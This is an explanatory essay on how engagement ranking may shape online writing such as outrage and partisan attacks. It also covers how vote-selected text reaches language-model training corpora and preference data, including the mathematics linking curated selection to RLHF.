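Robertson and colleagues quote the saying "if it bleeds, it leads", which comes from print newsrooms. In New York in the 1890s, Joseph Pulitzer's *World* and William Randolph Hearst's *Journal* competed for readers with crime, scandal and lurid reports of Spanish cruelty in Cuba. The American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898. Within two days, the *Journal* blamed an enemy, weeks before the Navy's inquiry reported.

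Editors chose those front pages without an algorithm, but they watched their sales, and newsboys sold many copies on the street, where a headline had to catch the eye of someone walking past. The papers therefore had their own slow selection process. A day's sales covered the whole paper, so an editor could learn little from them about whether a different headline on page five would have done better. Readers' appetite for sensation is old, but publishers can now measure it much more finely. Upworthy could compare four headlines for one story, and an engagement ranker makes a separate prediction for each post and reader.

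### What Congress learns from its followers

Members of the US Congress are useful to study because the same people write for several audiences over many years. For *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications*, Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters that members wrote between 2009 and 2022. The study has since appeared in the *American Political Science Review* (Petrova, 2026, *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*).

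Kistner and colleagues compared each post with the same member's average in the same two-year Congress, so the results don't merely reflect famous members being more combative. Attacks on the other party did far better than average:

| Attacks compared with the member's average post | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | +60% | +21% |
| Retweets or shares | +80% | +86% |
| Replies or comments | +79% | +93% |

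Posts about bipartisan work, help for constituents and achievements in office did worse than average. On Facebook, attacks had a larger advantage in comments than in likes, so a ranker that gives comments much more weight than likes would magnify that advantage.

Reactions to political posts are a poor guide to what voters want. Kistner and colleagues cite surveys and experiments in which people prefer a representative who describes achievements to one who attacks the other party. They call the mismatch between reactions and preferences a "social media feedback mirage". *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* describes a similar gap in 6,135 tweets by senators. Tweets that dismissed opponents got more likes and retweets than those that engaged with them constructively, but a broader sample of the public, if anything, preferred the constructive ones. The people who react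 to political posts are a small and unusual part of the audience, so a writer who learns from their reactions learns to suit unusual tastes.

### How likes can teach outrage

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) used two sets of Twitter users and two experiments to test whether writers change in response.

The researchers first needed a way to recognise outrage automatically. By their definition, people express moral outrage when they react to what they see as a moral violation with a feeling such as anger or disgust, and blame someone or want them punished. The researchers used this definition to label 26,000 tweets from five public controversies, then trained a classifier on them.

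They then collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers tested whether the likes and shares a user's outrage received one day predicted how much outrage the user posted the next. They adjusted for how much the user tweeted, how much outrage the user had posted in the past week, and how many likes and shares the user's other tweets had received.

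Users who got twice their usual feedback for an outraged tweet, such as ten likes and shares instead of five, posted 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Feedback mattered when it was better than the user's average over the previous week, as theories of learning from reward predict. This suggests that a steady supply of likes would not keep increasing outrage. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

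The effect was fairly specific to outrage. When the researchers repeated the analysis for negative tweets in general, they found a smaller effect in the political group and none in the other.

People also seemed to learn from what others posted. Users with more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for their own ideology, and likes affected them less. But angry people may choose extreme networks, so we can't tell from these data which came first.

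In each experiment, 120 participants used an imitation of Twitter and scrolled through 12 tweets from their "new" network. Nine of the 12 tweets expressed outrage for some participants, and none did for others. Over 30 rounds, participants then chose which of two political tweets to post, one expressing outrage and one neutral, and tried to collect as many likes as possible.

In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants in both groups increasingly chose them. Those who had scrolled through an outraged feed tended to choose outrage from the first round and learned less from the likes afterwards. In the second experiment, participants in the neutral network got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those. People learn from likes to post whatever the audience, or whoever controls the likes, rewards, whether or not it is angry.

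These experiments show that feedback can change what people post, but they may overstate the effect. Participants chose from ready-made tweets and were told to maximise likes, whereas most people who write online also care about being right or about what their family will think.

### The audience or the ranker?

The likes a writer sees depend on two quantities:

expected likes = number of people who see the post × probability that each of them likes it

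The number of likes a post gets depends on how likely each reader is to like it and on how many people see it, which the ranker largely determines. Suppose readers have a 2% chance of liking either a calm or an angry post by the same writer. If 1,000 people see each post, each gets 20 likes. Now suppose a ranker predicts more replies to the angry post and shows it to 3,000 people. It gets 60 likes, and the writer concludes that readers prefer anger, even though they are equally likely to like either post.

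Brady and colleagues make the same general point in their outrage study. Their Twitter data can't be used to separate the two causes, because the researchers counted likes and shares but not views. The figures for Congress have the same weakness. An attack could get 80% more retweets because more of its readers retweeted it, because Twitter showed it to more people, or both.

In the Bluesky experiment, an engagement-ranked feed caused no significant change in what people posted. This is weak evidence against the adaptation route, because the experiment changed what participants read but did little to change who read their posts. Most of their followers presumably used other feeds, so an angry post would have earned about as many likes as before. The experiment therefore tested whether people copy an angrier feed over a fairly short time, and hardly tested whether they adapt to the feedback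 that ranking produces.

A better test would change the ranker while keeping the audience and the writers the same. Facebook did roughly this in 2018, although not as an experiment.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that started conversations, especially between friends and relatives, which it called "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction (including an angry face) or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. The Decision Lab's *Social media and moral outrage* recounts that, according to internal memos, the new algorithm "rewarded outrage".

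The *Journal* also reported that Jonah Peretti, head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing unusually well and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them. In Poland, one political party's social media team told Facebook it estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the new algorithm.

This is direct testimony, from professionals who watched their numbers closely, that a ranking change altered what people wrote. But the 80% is the team's own estimate, and a party that had become nastier would have had good reason to blame an algorithm. A count of the party's posts before and after January 2018 would be stronger evidence, ideally compared with its leaflets or speeches, which Facebook didn't rank.

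Facebook later reduced the value of the angry reaction and set it to zero in September 2020. The *Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were no less active. So the company could keep much the same readers while showing them less provocative material.

### Writing that no ranker distributes

Email newsletters from members of Congress allow this kind of comparison because they reach subscribers without passing through a feed. If ranked feeds were the only reason members had grown more partisan, their newsletters should have stayed about as partisan as before.

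Kistner and colleagues placed every message on a scale from −1 (most Democratic) to 1 (most Republican) and measured the gap between the parties. From 2011 to the end of 2022, the gap grew by 0.31 on Twitter (from 0.46 to 0.77) and by 0.27 in newsletters (from 0.55 to 0.82). If newsletters showed exactly what would have happened without a ranker, ranking would account for only 0.04 of the increase on Twitter, or about an eighth.

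That estimate is probably too low. The same offices write the tweets and the newsletters, so a style they learned on Twitter could spread to email. The same politics also influenced both. Attacks on the other party rose from 5–10% of messages to 15–20%, with a sharp increase around Donald Trump's election in 2016, mostly among Democrats. Republicans accounted for most of the growing gap in partisan language, and much of their shift came from sitting members changing how they wrote, not from new members replacing them. The newsletters make it doubtful that a ranker alone caused those members to change their style.

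A study of Congress suggests the opposite. The British Psychological Society reports that members became less civil on Twitter over about a decade, with no similar change in their speeches on the House floor. The researchers blame Twitter's likes and retweets. However, House rules about how members address one another could have kept the speeches polite anyway. Incivility is also different from partisanship, so both studies may be right.

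Personal attacks also get politicians on television, where human editors choose what to cover. Rovine's *Insults Get Attention, Not Results, for Some U.S. Lawmakers* describes an analysis of more than 2.2 million public statements by members of the 2023–24 Congress. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *Republican lawmakers lead the trend of using insults to chase media attention*, that a member who devotes 5% of their communication to personal attacks gets about as much cable news coverage as one who devotes 45% to policy debate. The attacks brought no matching gain in votes or donations. Politicians who want television coverage would therefore have a reason to insult people even if every social media feed were chronological.

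News headlines started changing before ranked feeds became important. David Rozado, Ruth Hughes and Jamin Halberstadt (2022) used language models to classify 23 million headlines published by 47 American news outlets between 2000 and 2019, and found that headlines became more negative over the whole period. The share expressing anger roughly doubled, the share expressing fear rose even more, and neutral headlines became less common. Facebook did not exist in 2000, so its ranker can't have started the trend. The ranker might have sped it up, as might cable television, falling newspaper revenue or the events themselves.

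The date of a text is a poor sign of whether a ranker influenced it. An angry headline from 2018 could owe its tone to Facebook's ranking or to a change in journalism that was already under way.

### A model of competing writers

None of this explains why writers don't simply abandon quality if provocation is cheaper. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, answer with a game in which writers compete for a place in a reader's feed. Each writer chooses how much quality, q, to put into a post and how many tricks, g, such as sensational or offensive wording. In their simplified example of Twitter:

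- engagement score = q + g
- reader's benefit = q − g/t + α
- writer's cost = q + γg

Here t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of reading even an effortless post, and γ, which is below 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. Among posts whose benefit to the reader is at least zero, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement score, since the reader wouldn't read the others. The chosen writer earns 1, and every writer pays the cost of their post.

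Tricks and quality add equally to the score, but tricks are cheaper, so writers add tricks until the reader is about to leave. After that they need quality to make further tricks tolerable. The least quality that keeps the reader is g/t − α, or zero if that is negative. With t = 2, α = 1 and γ = 0.1, for example:

| Tricks | Least quality that keeps the reader | Engagement score | Writer's cost |
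|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

The main theorem is that if all readers are alike and tricks take effort, a post with more tricks never has lower quality at equilibrium, where no writer can gain by changing their own post. If readers differ in their tolerance for tricks, the same holds among the posts aimed at each type of reader.

By the same reasoning, raising the cost of tricks can reduce quality. In the example, a writer can use up to about 3.3 units of tricks and 0.67 of quality before the cost exceeds the reward of 1. If γ rises to 0.5, two units of tricks already cost 1, and no writer needs any quality to keep the reader. Immorlica and colleagues also show that engagement ranking can leave readers worse off than random recommendations, and can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because writers respond to the ranking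 rule.

The theorem's main prediction, that good writing and clickbait occur together, was tested on the survey of Twitter timelines by Milli and colleagues. The test used readers' ratings of the author's anger as a proxy for clickbait and a tweet's likes as a proxy for quality. Angrier tweets did have more likes, but the correlation was weak (0.13 in the ranked timeline and 0.09 in the chronological one). Likes may also rise because anger attracts them, or because Twitter showed angry tweets to more people, and neither would make the tweets any better. The theorem therefore explains how good writing and clickbait could occur together, but this test doesn't establish that they do.

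If the theorem describes real platforms, developers who want clean training text could not remove the tricks by keeping only the well-made posts, because those posts would contain the most tricks.

### A simulated platform

Real platforms differ in too many ways to show what would happen without engagement ranking, so some researchers build artificial ones. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg gave language models individual personas and let them post, repost and follow one another on a very simple platform that had no model for predicting engagement.

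Three familiar problems appeared anyway. Users mostly followed others with similar politics, a small elite received most of the attention, and politically extreme users had disproportionate influence. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, including hiding engagement counts and using "bridging" algorithms, which favour posts that appeal across political divides. The improvements were modest, and some remedies made things worse. Chronological order spread attention more evenly but increased the influence of extreme users.

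Larooij and Törnberg attribute the results to how networks grow. People repost what provokes a reaction, reposts introduce authors to new readers, and some of those readers become followers. This gives provocative authors an advantage even if nobody has programmed a feed to favour them.

This is a reason to doubt that removing engagement ranking would fix everything, but it is weaker evidence about angry writing than it may appear. The three problems concern who follows whom and who gets attention, so a platform could have all three even if its users were polite. The simulation's original feed did not predict engagement, but popularity still affected what users saw, because reposts made popular posts more visible. The feed was not purely chronological either, since chronological order was one of the remedies.

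The more serious objection is that the reasoning is circular. The simulated users are language models, which learn from text that includes a great deal of social media. If people learned from engagement rankers to write and repost provocatively, a model trained on their text could do the same on a platform without a ranker. The earlier rankers would then have helped cause the behaviour that seems to arise without one. Giving the model a persona doesn't solve this. A model asked to play a conservative pensioner has to draw on text by and about conservative pensioners, much of it from platforms that made the most combative ones the easiest to find.

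The objection makes the result ambiguous without disproving it. Larooij and Törnberg's explanation doesn't depend on language models, so researchers could test it with simple simulated users who follow fixed rules about what to repost. They could also repeat the simulation with models trained only on text from before social media. If extreme users gained just as much influence, habits learned from social media text would be a poor explanation.

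Circularity matters less when researchers use simulations to choose what to test on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) proposes using artificial users to compare several changes to a platform before any trial with humans, because trials are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict access to their data. A misleading simulation would waste a trial, but the trial would reveal the mistake.

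## How does ranked text get into training corpora?

Social media posts make up little of the training text in corpora whose developers have published their sources. In those described here, Reddit supplies at most about 3% of pretraining tokens, and no other social network is listed as a separate source. Audience votes have a wider influence, because several open corpora select text with a classifier trained partly on popular answers from one Reddit forum. Readers of that forum vote for explanations, so the classifier probably makes training text calmer. Its developers tested it on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning but not on tone.

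### Pages that Reddit users linked to

OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from web pages linked in Reddit posts that had earned at least 3 karma. It took this as a sign that other people had found the page interesting, educational or funny. The corpus contained about eight million documents. WebText is the simplest case of the selection route, in which popular text is more likely to be collected.

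Reddit users voted on links, and the corpus contained the linked pages, not the Reddit comments about them. A page's author may never have used Reddit. The karma threshold was also low. It separated links that a few people liked from links that nobody noticed, but gave a post with 40,000 karma no more weight than one with 4.

The links in WebText date from before 2018, more than three years before Reddit began ranking posts by predicted engagement. An engagement ranker in this narrow sense therefore could not have shaped the selection of links on Reddit itself.

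### Reddit comments in Dolma

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes the data it trains on. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes Ai2's three-trillion-token corpus, which includes text drawn from 378 million Reddit posts and comments from December 2005 to March 2023.

Ai2 removed comments with less than 3 karma. Soldaini and colleagues justify this with earlier research, which found that low-scoring comments are more likely to be deep in a thread and to lead to emotionally charged discussion. So Ai2 used votes partly to avoid heated arguments, whereas an engagement ranker might promote a comment because it starts one.

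Filtering comments by votes can't remove all the angry ones, because a furious comment may collect hundreds of votes if most of a forum agrees with it. It can also exclude polite comments that got no votes because nobody scrolled down to see them.

Dolma's length rules probably changed the tone of its Reddit text more than the vote threshold did. Ai2 dropped comments shorter than 500 characters and opening posts shorter than 400. Both minimums are above the 280-character limit for an ordinary post on X. Ai2 also removed posts that moderators had deleted, posts marked as adult, and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit forums.

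Ai2 also split the conversations in Dolma into separate comments. It had tried training small models on whole threads, partial threads and separate comments, and the separate comments gave the best benchmark results. A long comment therefore appears in Dolma without the post that prompted it or the replies it received. If a ranking algorithm led two people into an argument, the corpus doesn't show their comments as an exchange.

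### A classifier that learned from popular explanations

The best-documented influence of votes on ordinary web pages comes from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a project that set out to compare filters. It started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and trained otherwise identical models on differently filtered versions. Its best recipe first removes spam, repetitive pages and duplicates. A classifier then scores the remaining pages, and the top 10% become a corpus called DCLM-Baseline.

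Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 200,000 examples of text to favour and 200,000 of ordinary web text. Half of the favoured examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They joined each question to its highest-karma answer, choosing the longest if there was a tie. They used only questions with a score of at least 0, at least three comments, and a best answer with a score of at least 5. The ordinary examples were random pages from an earlier, cleaned version of the crawl.

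The classifier uses fastText, a simple and very fast program. In effect, it learns a weight for every word and every pair of neighbouring words. To score a page, it averages the weights and converts the average to a number between 0 and 1:

score(page) = 1 / (1 + e^(−average weight))

Words and phrases that are more common in the favoured examples raise a page's score. The program doesn't evaluate arguments or check facts. A page about boilers on a plumber's own website could enter the corpus because its phrases resemble those in popular forum answers.

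The top 10% of pages are not all that similar to ELI5, though. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the cutoff as a score of about 0.018. The classifier estimates that a page at the cutoff is about 54 times as likely to belong with the ordinary web pages as with the favoured examples. Such a page is still included because 90% of pages score lower.

Li and colleagues tried other sets of favoured examples, again keeping the top 10% of pages. The table gives the trained models' average scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

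| Favoured examples | Score of the resulting model |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

OpenWebText2 gave the worst result. It is an open imitation of WebText, so Reddit karma also helped determine its contents. The second row approximates the examples OpenAI used for GPT-3's filter, so votes on Reddit links were already influencing which other web pages were chosen in 2020.

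These comparisons don't show how much karma contributed to the winning classifier. Its negative examples were random web pages, so it wasn't trained to distinguish popular ELI5 answers from unpopular ones. If both kinds of answer use much the same words, training on the unpopular ones instead would barely change the filter. The forum's subject matter and writing style may matter more than its votes. A developer could test this by retraining the classifier on low-karma answers and counting how many web pages move across the cutoff.

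Li and colleagues also tested whether selecting pages by popularity improves a model. They divided pages into five bands by PageRank, which scores a website by how many other sites link to it and how well linked those sites are, and trained a model on each band. None of the five models did better than one trained on a random sample.

### The same filter in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Ai2 used DCLM-Baseline as the web text for OLMo 2, the second generation of its open models. According to Shi and colleagues, the other pretraining sources were code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedias, so Reddit was no longer a separate source.

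Ai2 also used votes and stars to select other training data for OLMo 2. For midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training, it included Stack Exchange questions with at least three votes and answers with at least five. The code in OLMo 2's training data came from GitHub projects with at least two stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Stars and votes on programming answers indicate popularity but are unlikely to indicate outrage.

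Ai2 trained a new classifier for its next generation of models, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Ai2 kept ELI5 and OpenHermes 2.5 as favoured examples and added UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of conversations with chatbots. The additions probably diluted Reddit's influence, although that depends on how many examples came from each source.

The new classifier affects both whether a page enters the training data and how often it appears there. Ai2 sorted web pages into 24 topics and ranked them by score within each topic. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of pages are thrown away and the top 5% appear seven times each. A small difference in score can therefore have a larger effect than under a simple cutoff.

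Political articles are ranked only against other political articles, and likewise for every other topic, so the classifier can't crowd out a whole subject. Ai2 set the size of each topic separately, by training many small models on different mixtures and seeing which did best on benchmarks. This greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. Any effect on the amount of political text would come mainly from the benchmarks, which are unrelated to users' votes.

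Ai2 used Reddit text again in Olmo 3's midtraining. It picked academically relevant forums and had GPT-4o mini turn posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of midtraining tokens. The questions may keep the facts in a comment, but they will keep little of its author's tone.

### What the classifier leaves out

A classifier that favors text resembling a few sources will reject good text of other kinds. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the DataComp-LM filter kept too little web text about code. Models trained on the text it kept were worse at predicting code than models trained on web text chosen for variety.

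News reports may score low for a similar reason. A report usually doesn't answer an explicit question or address the reader as "you", so it may share few phrases with ELI5 answers and chatbot instructions, even if it is well written. This is an inference from how the classifier works, and counting the news articles it keeps and rejects would test it.

Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" because they consider the criteria such filters use inherently ideological. They cite work by Suchin Gururangan and others, who tested a reconstruction of GPT-3's filter on American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The examples of good text the filter was trained on included pages selected by Reddit karma, so Reddit votes may have contributed to this bias.

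### Would popular explanations favour outrage?

Karma on ELI5 probably favours clarity more than outrage, because people go there to understand something and an angry reply that explains nothing doesn't help them. The moderators also require direct replies to be explanations. The experiments with imitation Twitter feeds showed that people learn to write what their audience rewards, which on ELI5 includes good analogies.

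Voting could have the opposite effect elsewhere. In a forum for supporters of one political party, the top answer to a question about the other party might be the most contemptuous one. A classifier trained on those answers would favor web pages with contemptuous phrases. The effect of a karma filter therefore depends on who votes and why they use the forum, so we can't predict it just from knowing that the votes came from Reddit.

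Most people who read an ELI5 answer can't check it, so they may upvote a neat, confident answer over an accurate one full of exceptions. If the votes bias the classifier in an undesirable way, it seems more likely to favor tidy simplifications than angry text.

### Filters that work against feed-style text

Other filters don't use votes but still remove much of what people write for feeds. For Olmo 3, rules about length, symbols, repetition, spam and language cut about 253 billion web documents to 39 billion. In Dolma, a rule against paragraphs without final punctuation marked 22.7% of the characters in its web text for removal. Short, unpunctuated posts full of hashtags would often fail these tests, whatever their tone.

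Toxicity filters target tone more directly. Ai2 trained two classifiers for Dolma, one for hateful language and one for sexual content, and compared two thresholds. The stricter threshold would have removed 29% to 35% of the web text and generally gave better benchmark results. Ai2 chose the more lenient one, which removed 5.5% to 7.3%, because the stricter one would have left Dolma short of its target size.

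A toxicity filter may let through a politely worded article that blames one group for everything. Ranked feeds seem to favour that kind of writing more reliably than rude language, so the filter may miss part of what rankers promote.

Filters for educational value remove much more text. For the FineWeb-Edu corpus, a language model graded sample pages by how useful they would be for teaching, and a classifier learned to predict the grades. Li and colleagues report 1.3 trillion tokens in FineWeb-Edu and 15 trillion in its parent corpus, FineWeb, so only about 9% of the tokens were kept. A page of partisan commentary would presumably get a low grade.

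Developers can also filter text without relying on anyone's opinion of what good text looks like. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) removes documents with an unusual mixture of common and rare words. In small-scale tests, models trained on the remaining text did better on average over 20 benchmarks than models trained on text selected by a fastText classifier. This method would catch keyword lists and garbled text, but an angry essay in normal English should pass.

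Developers may not always filter training text heavily. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. One used the full DataComp-LM recipe, which kept 2.1% of the tokens. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters, when trained for long enough, did best on the unfiltered sample.

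Mohri and colleagues tested how well the models predicted other text, not how they answered people. They estimate that training on the full 240-trillion-token crawl without filtering might start to beat basic filtering at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly nine million times the computation in DataComp-LM's largest training run. If developers stopped filtering, the ELI5 classifier would no longer influence which text is used, and models would train on far more comment sections and copied posts.

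### Votes as training labels

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic used votes as labels to train preference models, whose scores can then guide an assistant's training. The web contains millions of free comparisons, whereas paying people to compare answers is expensive.

The researchers made 1.1 million training pairs from Reddit. Each pair was two chains of comments under the same post that differed only in the last comment. The chain whose last comment had more upvotes was labeled "better". They made another 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia by matching page sections from before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism.

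Most of the data, 5.8 million pairs, came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. There, an answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded, with an extra point if the asker had accepted it. An answer with 7 upvotes got 3 points and one with 1,023 got 10. The rounding kept trivial differences in popularity out of the labels. For example, answers with 7 and 8 upvotes both got 3 points, so they could not form a pair unless the asker had accepted one of them.

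Reddit supplied only about 13% of the pairs, and Askell and colleagues used only the forums they thought had the best data. Their list includes ELI5, AskHistorians and science, along with lighter forums such as Showerthoughts and Damnthatsinteresting, but no general politics forum. As with the DataComp-LM classifier, the choice of forums probably removed much of the outrage before votes were considered.

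The preference model trained on the votes as an intermediate stage, before training on a smaller set of comparisons closer to the intended task. Including the votes made it more accurate than training on those comparisons alone, especially when there were few of them.

Askell and colleagues found that teaching a model to label texts as good or bad helped more than teaching it their exact order of popularity. They split each pair of texts into two exercises. In one, the model learned to label the more popular text "good"; in the other, it learned to label the less popular text "bad". This gave about 5 percentage points more accuracy than training on the ranking when the model was then trained on only 500 comparisons, and 2 points more with 5,000. They suspect that a model trained on the ranking later has to unlearn it, because texts are ranked differently in other tasks. If so, votes are useful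 for starting to teach a model people's preferences, but a poor choice for the final stage of training.

Upvotes also depend on when someone posts. An early comment has more time to collect votes and may appear higher on the page. Stanford Human Preferences, a later dataset of about 385,000 Reddit comparisons, includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later. This removes the early comment's head start, but not the effect of how Reddit ordered the comments afterwards.

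Developers continued to use votes as preference data after 2021. Meta trained the preference models for Llama 2, released in 2023, partly on Stack Exchange data and Stanford's Reddit comparisons. Since then, open developers have increasingly used language models to produce or judge the comparisons. Ai2, for example, built the preference pairs for Olmo 3 with Delta Learning, a method that contrasts a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's. The leading closed laboratories don't publish the data behind their current preference models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of it still comes from votes.

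### Licences and blocked crawlers

Open corpora contain few posts from the largest engagement-ranked networks partly because crawlers can't easily copy them. Much of Facebook, Instagram and X requires a login. Common Crawl also obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers should not copy. In 2024, Reddit changed its file to disallow most crawlers that had no agreement with the company.

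Some companies have access to data that Common Crawl lacks. Reddit licensed its data to Google and OpenAI in 2024, and told prospective investors that its data contracts were worth $203 million in total. The news publishers News Corp and Axel Springer licensed articles to OpenAI, while the *New York Times* sued it.

A licence can change the amount of text available, and it may also provide posts with their scores and reply structure attached, which makes it easier to filter posts by votes or use votes as labels. Neither Google nor OpenAI has explained in detail what it does with Reddit's scores.

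Social network owners have the most direct access to ranked text. Meta trains models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and xAI, which bought X in 2025, trains its Grok models on posts from X. These companies may use far more ranked text than any open corpus contains. They also hold engagement records, including viewing times and clicks that scrapers can't collect. Dolma and Olmo are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much ranked text Meta's models or Grok trained on.

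### How much training text has a ranker touched?

The table gives rough estimates for the open corpora, as shares of tokens, based on token counts in Soldaini and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Ettinger and colleagues. A dash means that Reddit was not a separate source, although the web crawl may include some Reddit pages.

| Corpus | Text taken from Reddit | Web text scored by a classifier that learned partly from ELI5 |
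|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 2.9% | 0% |
| DCLM-Baseline | – | 100% |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | – | 76% |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 5.9% (rewritten as questions) | about 27% |

Reddit text makes up 2.9% of Dolma, but only part of it dates from after Reddit began ranking by predicted engagement. The Reddit text covers more than 17 years, about two of them after the change. People wrote more on Reddit in later years, but even if a third of the text came from those two years, that third would be only about 1% of the corpus. In Olmo 3, the rewritten Reddit questions make up roughly 0.1% of the base model's training tokens.

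Exposure on this scale can't change the overall mixture much. Suppose ranking had raised the share of angry text on Reddit from 10% to 14%. In a corpus that is 2.9% Reddit, that would raise the total share of angry text by about 0.12 percentage points. A model might still learn a style from a small, distinctive part of its data.

The figures in the right-hand column are much larger, but they reflect a weaker connection to Reddit votes. They count every page considered for inclusion using a classifier trained partly on ELI5 examples. Most of the people who wrote those pages had nothing to do with Reddit, and the votes may have made little difference to which pages were selected. The two columns measure different things, so they shouldn't be added together.

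The adaptation route is harder to measure and could matter more than Reddit's direct share. News sites and blogs are on the open web, and since long before 2018 their writers have had reason to write what Facebook's algorithm would rank highly. In 2023 the *Washington Post* sorted the websites in C4, a widely used web corpus, and found that news and media accounted for about 13% of the text it could categorise, more than four times Reddit's share of Dolma.

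Ranked feeds did not shape all of that text. Some of it predates them, and some comes from outlets that never depended on them. A publisher might also change a headline to suit Facebook and leave the other 800 words unchanged. The 13% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the amount of news text shaped by feeds than to an estimate of it. It also excludes blogs, company pages and everything else people write hoping others will share it.

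Outsiders can't make even this rough calculation for the most capable models. Soldaini and colleagues noted in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, not even its size or where it came from. A useful disclosure would give the share of tokens from each platform and the years they cover. It would also have to identify the examples used to train each quality filter, because a list of Olmo 3's pretraining sources would not include Reddit.

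## Can a model absorb a ranker's objective just by learning to predict text?

A model that has only learned to predict text can write as if someone had trained it to be popular. If people pick the texts they like best and a model learns to imitate their picks, then in an idealised case its output will be the same as if its developers had rewarded it for pleasing those people. With real training data, the effect depends on how much of the corpus went through this kind of selection, and how many times.

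A model can imitate popular text without optimizing for popularity, and it may imitate that text only when the prompt looks like a feed.

### Picking one text out of several

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) make the argument most clearly in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They start with image generators. Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and the user enlarges the best one. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, so a model trained on it is trained on users' choices, without the rejected images or any record of why users rejected them.

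Ferbach and colleagues describe one round of this process in three steps:

1. The current model, which produces text (or images) x with probability p₀(x), generates K samples.
2. A person picks one of them. The probability of picking sample xₖ is e^r(xₖ) / Σ e^r(xⱼ), where the sum runs over all K samples.
3. A new model learns to imitate the picked samples. The mathematics assumes that it does so perfectly.

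The reward r(x) measures how much people like x. If e^r is twice as large for one text as for another, people offered both are twice as likely to pick the first as the second.

When K is very large, the new model's distribution has a simple form:

p₁(x) = p₀(x) e^r(x) / Z

Z is the average of e^r(x) over the old model's output, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. This operation, called exponential tilting, is the same calculation as for the selection route, with e^r(x) in place of the chance that a text gets collected. With small K the tilt is weaker, because a good text only has to outrank a few others. No text can become more than K times as likely in one round.

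In this argument, r stands for whatever decided which texts reached the corpus, such as karma, and not for the ranker's own scores.

### The match with reward training

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A preference model scores the assistant's answers, and training adjusts the assistant to get higher scores. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training for the score alone goes wrong because the best strategy is then to produce the single highest-scoring text every time.

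To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

J(π) = average of r(x) − β × D(π‖p₀)

where π is the new model and the average is over its output. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(x) log(π(x)/p₀(x)). It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the new model concentrates on texts that the old one rarely produced. The number β sets how much this costs.

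Substituting the definition of D and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × D(π‖π*), where π*(x) = p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

and Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. The first term doesn't depend on π, and D is never negative, so the best possible model is π* itself. With β = 1, this is exactly the distribution that one round of selection produces. After t rounds of selection the weight is e^(t·r(x)), which matches RLHF with β = 1/t. Each further round therefore has the same effect as loosening the penalty.

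Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the reward rises with every round, for any K of at least 2. More precisely, the average of e^r grows by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (largest value of e^r)

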